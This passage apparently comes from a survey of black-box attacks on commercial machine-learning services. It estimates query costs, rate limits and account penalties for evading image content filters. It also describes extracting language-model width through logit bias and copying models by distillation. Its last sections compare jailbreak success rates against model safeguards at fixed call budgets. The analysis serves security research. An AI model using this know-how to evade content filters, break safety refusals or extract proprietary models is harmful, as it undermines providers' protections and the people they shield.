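A service that keeps no history of queries can still make an attack expensive or slow. Operators charge for answers, cap the number of requests and close accounts that break their rules. Few papers on attacks calculate what their queries would cost or how long they would take under these conditions, though the arithmetic is simple.

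### What the published counts would cost

In 2018, Clarifai charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries for its detector of indecent images. Large image-recognition services are now cheaper. In September 2025, Google Cloud charged $1.50 per 1,000 pictures for label detection, for up to five million pictures a month. Amazon Rekognition costs $1.00 per 1,000 pictures for the first million in a month and $0.80 per 1,000 for the next four million.

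The table applies these prices to query counts from earlier sections, all for attacks on one photograph. It ignores free allowances and assumes the attacker sends all the queries within a month.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Queries | Clarifai, 2018 | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, untargeted | All scores | 197 (average) | $0.47 | $0.30 | $0.20 |
| RayS, untargeted | Label | 748 (average) | $1.80 | $1.12 | $0.75 |
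| Square Attack, targeted | All scores | 2,859 (median) | $6.86 | $4.29 | $2.86 |
| NES, targeted | All scores | 11,550 (median) | $28 | $17 | $12 |
| NES, targeted | Top class and its score | 49,624 (median) | $119 | $74 | $50 |
| NES, targeted | Label | 2.7 million (median) | $6,480 | $4,050 | $2,360 |

At the newer prices, 10,000 queries, the common cap per image, cost $10 to $15, which many attackers could afford if they need only one image. Google also gives each customer 1,000 free label detections a month, enough for an average untargeted attack with either Square Attack or RayS.

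Better attacks have lowered the cost more than cheaper services have. The median number of queries for a targeted attack with full scores fell by a factor of four from NES to Square Attack. Google's price is about 40% below Clarifai's 2018 price, and Amazon's is nearly 60% below it.

The cheapest rows may not apply to the service being attacked. Ilyas and colleagues report that Google Cloud Vision returned at most ten classes in 2018, so a targeted attacker there would have had to start from the $74 row rather than the $17 row. The query counts also come from networks the researchers ran themselves, without the restrictions of a commercial service.

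Prices matter more to someone who attacks many images, such as a researcher. The label-only test by Ilyas and colleagues covered 100 images. At the median query count and Clarifai's price, running it on a live service would have cost about $648,000. Debenedetti and colleagues note that the few label-only attacks tested on commercial systems used only three to five images because of the expense. Success rates on real services are therefore much less certain than those on ImageNet networks.

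The price per query can change a paper's conclusion. The label-only membership test by Choquette-Choo and colleagues uses 2,500 queries per record, which cost 25 cents at the price they assumed. At the image-recognition prices above, those queries would cost $2.50 to $3.75, and testing 1,000 people would cost $2,500 to $3,750 instead of $250.

### Rate limits and waiting times

In August 2026, Google Cloud allowed each project 1,800 label detections a minute, the same rate that Chen, Carlini and Wagner used in their 2019 calculations. Customers divide their use of Google's services into projects. One request can contain up to 16 pictures, but every picture counts toward the limit, so batching does not raise it.

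At this rate, 11,550 queries take just over six minutes, 49,624 take 28 minutes and 2.7 million take 25 hours. The limit allows almost 2.6 million queries a day, which would cost about $3,900. Most attackers would run out of money before the limit delayed them much. A customer can also give a reason and apply for a higher limit, and queries from one project do not count towards another project's limit.

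An attacker can reach the maximum rate only by sending many pictures at once, and some attacks do not allow that. NES can send all 50 pictures of a step together because none of them depends on the answers to the others. In Square Attack, each picture depends on the previous answer, so the pictures must be sent one at a time. If every answer takes half a second (an invented figure), the 2,859 queries of a targeted Square Attack take 24 minutes. NES needs about four times as many queries, 11,550, but finishes in six minutes.

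Social networks set much lower limits. X, formerly Twitter, allowed 2,400 posts a day when Debenedetti and colleagues checked in 2023. At that rate, one account could complete an average RayS attack within a day, but it would need five days for a median NES attack with full scores and three years for 2.7 million posts. Only the RayS attack is plausible with one account, even if X does not detect the thousands of similar images.

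### A commercial multimodal model for 15 to 21 cents

In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) attacked three multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text and answer in words. They slightly changed a picture so that the model would describe it as a different picture they had chosen. They used the models' answers to guide the attack but computed the changes on surrogate models. They also tested a version that queries an openly available model instead of the target while preparing the attack.

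| Target | Fees for 121 queries | Success with queries to the target | Success without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $0.154 | 97% | 93% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | $0.207 | 85% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.213 | 70% | 64% |

These queries cost between $1.27 and $1.76 per 1,000, close to Google's price for labelling pictures. The attack is cheap because most of the computation runs on the attacker's own computer, which took about nine minutes to prepare one picture. The fees in the table exclude the cost of that computer.

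The queries add little to the success rate. On 100 pictures, they cost $15 to $21 and produced four to six more successes, or $3.50 to $5.20 per extra success. With so few pictures, some of the difference may be due to chance. Sending 361 queries per picture instead of 121 changed the results by at most two percentage points.

The perturbation bound had a much larger effect. The results in the table are for changes of up to 16/255 in each pixel value. When the researchers halved the bound to 8/255, the version with queries succeeded on 82% of pictures against GPT-5, 46% against Gemini and 5% against Claude.

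Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also used a lenient test of success, which required an automatic comparison to give the two descriptions a similarity of at least 0.3. Under a stricter test, which required all three keywords chosen for the second picture, the success rates fell to 22%, 17% and 13%. The fee per success therefore depends heavily on what output the attacker needs. Limits on language-model accounts could raise the fee further.

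### Queries that bring a penalty

All these sums charge the same price for every query. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for a model whose job is to keep out forbidden material, because uploads that it blocks can cost the user an account. They call these queries flagged, and write the cost of an attack as:

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the total number of queries, and Q_flagged is the number that are flagged. Every query costs c₀, which covers fees, bandwidth and the delay from rate limits. Each flagged query costs an additional c_flagged.

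The filter flags queries based only on the classifier's output, whatever the image really contains. It flags a picture of a puppy that it misclassifies as pornography, but does not flag a successful adversarial example.

Debenedetti and colleagues compared five label-only attacks on ResNet-50 and also counted the flagged queries. ImageNet has no forbidden class, so they treated each photograph's correct class as the one a filter would block.

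The last column of the table converts flagged queries into accounts by dividing them by seven and rounding up. The divisor comes from Meta's published rules as of October 2023, under which a user could not post for a day after seven violations, or for 30 days after ten. Further violations could end in the loss of the account.

| Distance to reach | Attack | Flagged queries | Share of all queries | Accounts, at seven flagged queries each |
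|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance of 10 | Opt | 4,975 | 51% | 711 |
| ℓ2 distance of 10 | Boundary Attack | 3,843 | 84% | 549 |
| ℓ2 distance of 10 | Sign-OPT | 1,528 | 53% | 219 |
| ℓ2 distance of 10 | HopSkipJump | 953 | 54% | 137 |
| ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 | HopSkipJump | 1,789 | 50% | 256 |
| ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 | RayS | 244 | 74% | 35 |

The share is about half for most of these attacks because their probes land on each side of the decision boundary about equally often.

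If a usable account cost $5 (an invented price), HopSkipJump's 137 accounts for one picture would cost $685, while its 1,752 queries would cost $2.63 at Google's price for label detection. A paper that reports only the query count leaves out nearly all of this attacker's expense.

Score-based attacks would do no better on such a platform. They usually start from the forbidden picture itself, and with only two classes, "allowed" and "forbidden", they succeed at the first query that is not flagged, so every earlier query counts as a violation. An average untargeted Square Attack, with 197 queries, would be flagged 196 times and use up 28 accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues also doubt that any security system of this type would show its scores.

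### The test on a commercial detector

Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial detector of indecent images, using 200 pictures. To avoid collecting new ones, they took pictures from ImageNet that another classifier had confidently marked as indecent. The detector rated each picture from 1 ("highly unlikely" to contain nudity or adult content) to 5 ("highly likely"), and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as flagged.

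They compared RayS with a version of their own that sends fewer flagged queries. These are the median numbers of queries needed to bring the median change down to 32/255 in each pixel value:

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts, at seven flagged queries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Modified version | 311 | 79 | 12 |

RayS needs 86 fewer queries than the modified version, which makes it the better attack by the usual measure, but 93 more of its queries are flagged. Under the cost formula, the modified version is cheaper when the penalty for a flagged query exceeds 0.92 times the price of an ordinary query (86/93). The penalty is far higher than that on any platform that suspends accounts.

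The estimates of 25 and 12 accounts are rough, and would fall to 18 and 8 if the attacker used each account until its tenth violation. The formula also assigns the same penalty to every flagged query, while Meta's penalties increased in steps, with the first restriction at the seventh violation. An attack with very few flagged queries might therefore incur no penalty, which the formula cannot represent.

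Nobody lost an account in this test. The detector is a paid service whose customers routinely send it indecent pictures, and it charges the same for every picture. The penalties would apply only on a platform that used such a detector to police its own users. They protect a platform less if outsiders can buy queries to the same detector elsewhere.

### Whole-number pixel values

The commercial detector was much harder to fool than the ImageNet classifier. RayS had reached a median change of 8/255 with 328 queries against ResNet-50, but 225 queries against the detector only brought it down to 32/255. People can notice a change that large, though they can still tell what the picture shows.

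Debenedetti and colleagues think the main reason is that a real service accepts only ordinary image files, which store colour values as whole numbers. RayS normally measures the distance to the decision boundary to within 0.001 of the brightness range, about a quarter of the smallest step these files can store.

Image files store brightness in whole steps, so RayS misses any improvement that doesn't cross a whole step. Suppose the boundary is 12.4 steps from the original in the old direction and 12.1 in the new one. The attacker would see this improvement with exact decimals, but in an image file the picture has to change by 13 steps in both cases, so the attacker sees no difference and discards a useful move.

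The test does not isolate this effect, because the detector is also a different model with a different task. Running RayS on ResNet-50 with whole-number images would help to isolate it. The problem also affects other label-only attacks, and it should have a larger effect on those that measure even smaller differences. Query counts from experiments with exact decimals are therefore probably too low for real services, even when the experiments assume the right price and level of access.

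### How much more a flagged query costs

A modified attack may send more queries in total so that fewer are flagged. Whether this helps the attacker depends on how much worse a flagged query is than an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that it is 1,000 to 10,000 times worse. They reasoned that one account could make that many times more harmless posts than forbidden ones, since X allowed 2,400 posts a day and probably suspended accounts after five to ten violations. Facebook similarly let users upload 1,000 photographs to an album.

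The lower end of this range fits their figures better. With 2,400 posts a day and five to ten violations, the ratio for one day is between 240 and 480. It reaches about 1,000 after three days, and they think a successful attack should last a few days at most. A ratio of 10,000 would take three weeks.

The modified version of RayS costs less than the original at any realistic ratio between the cost of a flagged query and that of an ordinary one. For attacks that aim at a small ℓ2 distance, the ratio matters a great deal. One modified version of HopSkipJump reduced the flagged queries on ImageNet by a factor of 1.56, from 953 to about 610, but raised the other queries from about 800 to more than 1.1 million. This lowers the total cost only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that attacks of this type may not be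 worth their cost against real security systems.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that counting only flagged queries is as one-sided as counting only the total. They describe an attacker on X who opens a new account after ten violations or 2,400 posts, whichever comes first. If an attack sends a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones, the flagged queries use up ten accounts, but the ordinary ones use up about 400. For the modified HopSkipJump above, the violations alone would take about 61 accounts and the posts about 470, whereas the original attack would have needed 96 accounts.

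An attacker who waits until the next day instead of opening another account would need fewer accounts, so these numbers depend on how urgent the attack is. The example still shows why a paper needs to report both counts.

Salmani and colleagues set the cost of an ordinary query to 1 and the cost of a flagged one to c*:

cost = Q_flagged × c* + Q_other × 1

In the earlier formula, a flagged query costs c₀ + c_flagged, so c* equals 1 + c_flagged/c₀. Most label-only attacks are designed as if c* were 1, and the modified attacks by Debenedetti and colleagues are designed as if it were infinite. Salmani and colleagues adapted four existing attacks so that the attacker can set c* to any value and the attack balances flagged and unflagged queries accordingly.

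They gave each attack a fixed budget and measured how small a change it found on 500 ImageNet photographs. These are the results for HopSkipJump on one classifier. The third column gives the calculated number of queries the original attack can make within the budget if half of them are flagged.

| Cost of a flagged query | Amount to spend | Queries for the original attack | Median ℓ2 distance, original | Median ℓ2 distance, adapted |
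|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | about 6,700 | 2.24 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 2.77 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 150,000 | about 3,000 | 4.66 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | about 500 | 23.72 | 12.28 |

When a flagged query counts as only two or five ordinary ones, the adapted attack is slightly better. When it counts as 100 or 1,000, the adapted attack roughly halves the size of the change. The published version, *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (2026), summarises the gain across attacks more cautiously, as a reduction of up to 40% in some settings.

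The last row also shows how strongly penalties protect a model. With a penalty of 1,000 per flagged query, a total budget of 250,000 allows only 500 ordinary HopSkipJump queries. Even the adapted attack, with a median distance of 12.28, did much worse at this penalty than the original does when the penalty is low.

Salmani and colleagues also tested the extreme case in which only flagged queries count. All four adapted attacks needed fewer flagged queries than the modified HopSkipJump that Debenedetti and colleagues designed for this case. The number of flagged queries an attack needs is therefore likely to fall further with more research, as the total number of queries did between 2017 and 2020.

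The method assumes that the decision boundary is nearly flat close to the picture, which may not hold for every model. It also allows only two prices, while on a real platform some kinds of forbidden content could bring much heavier penalties than others.

### What attackers do in practice

There is little direct evidence that anyone outside research runs these attacks against moderated platforms. Debenedetti and colleagues note that earlier studies of real malware detectors, copyright systems and content blockers either assumed full access to the model or used transfer attacks. Researchers have run label-only attacks on commercial systems, but those systems sell answers to queries and do not appear to check the queries for forbidden content. This section therefore calculates the numbers of accounts from published rules, and nobody has confirmed them on a live platform.

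Debenedetti and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, whose title begins "Real attackers don't compute gradients", as a reminder that realistic attacks are hard to model. The phishing pages in NIST's taxonomy fit that title, because their makers had altered them with simple image edits. This is only one case, though, and the sample would not have included pages that the detector confidently classified as legitimate.

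Simple methods also make sense when flagged queries are heavily penalized. Suppose a spammer has many forbidden pictures and doesn't mind which one gets through, and the filter misses 5% of them (an invented figure). On average, 19 pictures are flagged for each one that passes. The modified RayS had 79 flagged queries for a single picture. A transfer attack that works one time in five would have four flagged attempts per success.

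An attacker who needs one particular picture to pass cannot rely on such averages. If a transfer attack on that picture fails, the attacker has to try again with another version or switch to an interactive attack and accept the flagged queries. Training a surrogate on the platform's own answers also gets queries flagged, because the training set has to include forbidden pictures. If half of the 800 queries in the attack by Papernot and colleagues were flagged, the attacker would use up 58 accounts but could then use the surrogate for many pictures.

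### Assumptions for four settings

A query budget is realistic only for a particular setting. On a paid service, 10,000 queries are a small expense. On a moderated platform, the same number could lose the attacker hundreds of accounts. On a device the attacker owns, such as a phone that recognises its owner's face, they may require only time. If the phone processed ten queries a second (an invented rate), even 2.7 million would take just over three days, provided it did not lock after a few failures.

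| Setting | Level of output to assume | What limits the attacker | What a paper should report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid recognition service | Whatever the service returns, often scores for the top classes; whole-number images | Fees, requests per minute, any monitoring for near-copies | Total queries per image and their price; 10,000 cost about $10 to $15 |
| Moderated platform | Only whether the filter blocks the post | Violations per account, posts per day, the price of accounts | Flagged and total queries separately, with the assumed ratio of their costs |
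| Device in the attacker's hands | Usually only the decision | The speed of the device, the attacker's own computing time, any lock after failed attempts | Running time as well as total queries; millions may be realistic |
| No query access | Nothing before the final attempt | The quality of the surrogates, the consequences of a failed attempt | Success rate on the first attempt, and the work of obtaining the surrogates |

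## Language-model services since 2023

Operators of commercial language models, like operators of image classifiers, decide how much of each result to return and how many queries a customer may send.

### Log-probabilities and plain text

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To choose the next token, it calculates a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which for GPT-4 has about 100,000 entries. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities:

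pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … )

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its probability. A service that reveals the probabilities usually returns their logarithms, called log-probabilities. A probability of 0.5 has a log-probability of −0.69, and one of 0.01 has −4.61.

| Access | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based | Confidence for every class | Log-probability of every token in the vocabulary |
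| Top-k | Confidence for the k most likely classes | Log-probabilities of the k most likely tokens |
| Label-only | The predicted class | The text |

An attacker learns more from text than from an image label. The label of a two-class filter holds at most one bit, while one token out of 100,000 can hold almost 17, and an answer may run to hundreds of tokens. But an attacker learns little from text about the tokens that the model did not choose. If the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, an attacker can estimate a token's probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often the token appears. A token with a probability of 0.01 would appear about 100 times in 10,000 answers, which gives its probability to within roughly 10%. A service that returns the log-probability gives a more precise figure in one query.

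*Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) found that attackers without log-probabilities can also get a comparison signal from a model's own text answers.

### Why the scores reveal a model's width

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) used log-probabilities to extract exact information about commercial language models, including the width of their hidden layer. Because larger models tend to be wider, the width gives a clue to a model's size, which OpenAI and Google had kept secret for their main models.

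Just before it chooses a token, the model has reduced the whole prompt to a list of h numbers, and h is the width. The final layer holds h weights for each token. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the h numbers by that token's weights and adds up the results. In matrix form:

z = W × g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the list of h numbers, W is the table of weights and z is the list of all logits. The model calculates every entry in z, which may have 100,000 of them, from only h numbers. The first Llama models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width h between 4,096 and 8,192.

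A tiny model might have three tokens and a width of two, with weights (1, 0) for the first token, (0, 1) for the second and (1, 1) for the third. A prompt that produces the hidden numbers (2, 1) then gives the logits (2, 1, 3), and one that produces (1, 4) gives (1, 4, 5). The third logit is always the sum of the first two, so every possible set of logits lies in one plane of a three-dimensional space.

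An attacker who doesn't know the weights can still find the plane. Suppose a third prompt gives the logits (4, 9, 13). This is the first answer plus twice the second, so it lies in the same plane. Every later answer is also a combination of the first two, so the attacker concludes that the width is two.

For a real model, the attacker sends more random prompts than the model's width, h, and counts how many of the answers are independent. Rounding errors make every answer look slightly independent, so Carlini and colleagues used singular values, which measure how far the answers extend in each independent direction. The values drop sharply after the last real direction. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values.

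Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models, and their dimension counts were off by at most one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they counted 757 dimensions instead of 768, then found on closer inspection that the model uses only 757.

The same answers reveal the final layer's weights, but only up to an unknown h × h matrix. For example, doubling all the weights and halving all the hidden numbers leaves every logit unchanged. The method works only on the last layer because earlier layers contain nonlinear steps.

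### Recovering the scores through the API

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias setting let customers add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens, for example to stop the model from using a certain word. An attacker could use it to push any token into the top five.

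Suppose the most likely token has a logit of 10 and a rare one has a logit of 2. The attacker adds 20 to the rare token's logit, which makes it 22. The service now returns a log-probability of almost 0 for the rare token and about −12 for the other. The attacker needs only the original difference between the two logits, which is the new difference of 12 minus the added 20, or −8.

Each query reveals the scores of four tokens relative to the most likely token, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take about 25,000 queries per prompt. To find the model's width, h, however, the attacker needs scores for only slightly more than h tokens on each of slightly more than h prompts. For a width of 2,048, that takes about 2,048 × 2,048 / 4, or 1.05 million, queries. Doubling the width quadruples the number of queries.

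OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to try the attack on five of its models:

| Model | Width | Queries to find the width | Cost of the width | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
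| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two.

These query counts are far above any budget in the image papers, yet the fees are low. Forty million queries for $200 is half a cent per 1,000. At Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 pictures, the same number of queries would cost $60,000. Language-model services charge by the token, and these queries could consist of a one-token prompt and a one-token answer, plus a few tokens of overhead on some models. A query budget for a language model is therefore a poor guide to cost unless it also gives the length of the queries.

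### Extraction from text alone

Carlini and colleagues also measured how much harder the attack becomes when the service returns fewer scores. These are the queries needed for each logit and the precision of the result:

| What the service returns | Queries per logit | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | 0.25 | 23 bits |
| Top log-probability | 1 | 6.1 bits |
| Text only | 3.7 | 18 bits |

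When a service returns only text, the attacker raises a token's bias until the model outputs that token. The bias needed shows how far the token's logit was below the highest one, much as label-only attacks on images measure the distance to the decision boundary. A binary search on one token at a time takes about ten queries per logit, and searching for several tokens at once reduces this to 3.7.

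Without log-probabilities, the attack thus needs about 15 times as many queries. For logistic regression in 2016, the factor was about 50. The middle row looks worse than the last because the middle row's test also restricted the logit bias to a single small step, which makes the result sensitive to rounding.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

According to the researchers' post about the work, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they found the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on commercial services. They notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

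Both companies limited queries that use logit bias and log-probabilities together. On OpenAI's developer forum, users in the thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* reported that from about 4 March, the bias no longer affected the log-probabilities they received. They could also get the top 20 log-probabilities instead of the top five. The attack became harder even though OpenAI returned more scores, because attackers could no longer use the bias to choose which tokens those scores belonged to.

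The attack needs more queries after the change but is still possible, because the text-only version requires only logit bias. Removing logit bias would stop every version that Carlini and colleagues describe, but customers would lose a setting they use to keep a model's output within a fixed format, among other things. Anthropic had never offered the setting, so its models were not vulnerable.

Carlini and colleagues considered several other defences. A service could replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would keep some of its uses. It could add noise to the logits, though this would somewhat reduce the quality of the answers. It could also make the model look wider than it is, as they did with GPT-2 Small, which then appeared to have a width of 1,024.

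A service could also limit the number of bias queries per prompt, but it would need to keep one shared history of all its customers' queries, as Blacklight does.

### The same weakness as a tool for customers

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the weakness at the same time. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a February 2024 version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but they estimated the model's width at 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only make a model look wider. They put the cost at under $1,000.

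This estimate is less certain than the widths in the table, which OpenAI confirmed. About 500 of the outputs would have to be faulty to explain the difference. Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that the model has around 7 billion active parameters, because most known models of that width do. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token could be much larger in total.

Their method also reduces the number of queries needed for later prompts. In the three-token example, anyone who knows the plane can calculate the third logit from the first two. Similarly, an attacker who has mapped a model's outputs once can calculate all the logits for a new prompt from a subset about as large as the model's width. For a model with 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, each new prompt then takes about 800 queries instead of at least 20,000. The attacker can also publish the map for others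 to use.

Finlayson and colleagues thought providers might do well to leave the weakness in place. Two different models are very unlikely to have outputs that lie in the same space, so customers could use that space as a signature to check which model a service is running. If the log-probabilities change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably changed hidden instructions or retrained part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has changed the final layer as well.

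The argument against their view is that if the provider offers these checks to customers, competitors can use them too. But it is doubtful that competitors would gain much. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer, and neither team could extract the rest of the model.

### What the remaining scores reveal

Even without logit bias, the top 20 log-probabilities reveal information the provider may not have meant to publish. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified the number format of a model's logits from a single query. Formats with fewer bits make a model cheaper to run but store numbers less precisely.

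The softmax function shifts all logits by the same amount, so undoing the shift should restore every value to a number that the model's number format can store. For example, if a very coarse format could store only multiples of 0.25 and the service returned log probabilities of −0.62, −1.37 and −2.87, adding 0.12 would give −0.50, −1.25 and −2.75, which are all multiples of 0.25. Three values might fit by luck, but 20 are very unlikely to. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

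Scores can also reveal information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) examined models that answer yes-or-no questions about pictures. The two highest logits revealed the amount and type of noise in a picture, which affect the answer. Somewhat larger sets of top logits also revealed features of the picture unrelated to the question. Someone who sees only the scores, perhaps in a stored log, might therefore learn private details about the picture.

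### Which OpenAI models return log-probabilities

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main API, still lists log-probabilities as an optional output. Whether a customer can get them depends on the model and on its reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* gives the rules for the GPT-5 models.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Log-probabilities |
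|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | Any | No, the request causes an error |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | None | Yes |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Any other setting | No, the request causes an error |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low or higher, "none" is not available | Probably not |

The last entry is an inference. OpenAI does not let customers switch off reasoning in GPT-6.1 Sol, so the model returns no log-probabilities if the rule for GPT-5.2 still holds.

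The service does not always behave as documented. In spring 2026, developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* compared several models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives for each token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives failed with a server error. One developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4.

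An attacker who targets an OpenAI model while it is reasoning should therefore expect to receive only text. A paper that assumes access to log-probabilities needs to specify the model, the settings and the date.

### Copying a model through its answers

One layer is worth much less to a competitor than a model that can do the same work. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the answers of a stronger model, the teacher. Papernot and colleagues did a small version of this in 2016 when they trained surrogates on labels.

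In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both accused others of copying their models' abilities in this way without permission. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) summarises the companies' statements. OpenAI alleges that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used automated access and sent its queries through third-party services that disguised their origin. Anthropic describes carefully designed prompts, some aimed at particular skills and others at a wide range of tasks. Anthropic and Google both describe defences such as monitoring for coordinated activity, which might reveal that many accounts belong to the same copier.

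The companies base these claims on their own query logs, which outsiders cannot inspect, and the companies have a commercial interest in stopping competitors. The claims are plausible because distillation works well and needs only ordinary access, but they are a weak basis for estimating how common such copying is or how many queries it takes.

A detector that looks for near-copies would find little here, because a copier wants varied answers and so sends varied prompts.

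### Queries, prompts and interface

Libon and colleagues argue that a single query budget does not describe a copier well enough. They propose three separate parts:

- The query budget, Q, is the total number of queries the attacker can send.
- The data budget, D, is the number of different prompts the attacker has.
- The interface profile, P, lists what the attacker can send, what the provider does to the answer and what it returns.

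Q and D differ because good prompts can be harder to get than answers. Suppose a copier has D = 5,000 mathematics problems with known solutions, and the teacher solves 70% of them. With Q = 5,000 queries, the copier gets about 3,500 correct answers to train on. With Q = 20,000, it can ask each question four times and keep a correct answer if there is one. If the attempts were independent and all the problems equally hard, the copier would get a correct answer to 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%, of the problems, which is about 4,960. If Q is smaller than D, the copier has to choose which prompts to send.

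The interface profile covers much more than whether a service returns scores or labels. Some services let a customer write the start of an answer for the model to continue. DeepSeek supports this, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Some services show only a summary of the model's reasoning, as OpenAI does for its o-series models. A student model trained on the full reasoning would learn how to solve a problem, so showing only a summary withholds useful training data, much as returning only a label withholds the scores.

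Libon and colleagues used their framework to re-examine antidistillation sampling, a defence that changes the teacher's choice of words to make its answers less useful for training a student model. In the range of settings they studied, the defence lowers the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%. In the original test, the attacker sends each of 5,231 prompts once and trains on the unaltered answers.

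The protected answers often contain repetitive passages. When Libon and colleagues deleted these passages before training, the student model became significantly more accurate without any extra queries. They also varied the number of queries and whether the attacker could write the start of an answer. They concluded that the defence looks effective against some of these attackers but not others.

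The framework counts only queries and prompts, and leaves out computation on the attacker's own machines. Libon and colleagues reason that a provider can control access to its API but not what happens on someone else's computers. For attacks on images, Suya and colleagues had argued that papers should report running time as well. Leaving out the attacker's computation makes sense for judging a defence, but is less useful for judging whether copying a model is worth the expense, since training a large student model can cost far more than the queries.

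### Safety tests with equal numbers of calls

Query budgets also matter in tests of a language model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input designed to get an answer anyway. Researchers usually report a jailbreak's success rate over a set of harmful requests, but the number of attempts often differs between attacks.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, compared 11 published jailbreaks with the same limit on target calls, meaning answers from the model under attack. ASR stands for attack success rate. They give three reasons for counting target calls:

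- Every black-box attack needs them, while only some attacks use a second model to write prompts.
- Services restrict them through rate limits and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests.
- Researchers can count them exactly. The amount of computation inside a commercial model, which some other studies use as the measure, is something outsiders can only estimate.

They ran the attacks on five models with 200 harmful requests, and another model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the range of the five models' averages.

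| Type of attack | Attacks tested | Most calls per request | Average success rate | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 3 | 5 to 8 | 24% to 91% | Not reported |
| Random variations of the request | 1 | 100 | 81% | 42.5 |
| Prompts written by another model | 7 | 100 | 28% to 99% | 3.9 to 80.4 |

Two simple attacks, the best set of eight templates and random variation, each beat six of the seven attacks that use another model. Success also depended heavily on the target. One attack succeeded on 98% of requests to one model and on none to another.

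The ranking of the attacks changed with the query budget. On the smallest Llama model tested, the TAP attack succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, which uses random variations. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

The average number of calls has the weakness described earlier for image attacks, because a failed request counts as 100 calls. Against GPT-4o, Best-of-N succeeded on 54.5% of requests and averaged 64.2 calls per request. Failed requests contribute 45.5 calls to that average, so the successful ones averaged about 34. The researchers also plotted the success rate at every budget up to 100 calls.

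The attack with the fewest target calls, 3.9 on average, made many calls to the model that wrote its prompts. He and colleagues count the two kinds of call separately, and no attack of this type was the most efficient for both. They then designed an attack to reduce both. It succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 target calls, with an average of 7.19 calls to the prompt-writing model. This result is not directly comparable with those in the table, because they used a different judge.

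Comparing attacks at an equal number of calls to the target is fairer, but a call that could get an account suspended still counts the same as one that goes unnoticed.

### Success over many attempts

A safeguard that almost always works can still fail against a patient attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

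1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 1%, the probability of at least one success is 9.6% in ten attempts, 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% in 100, and above 99.99% in 1,000.

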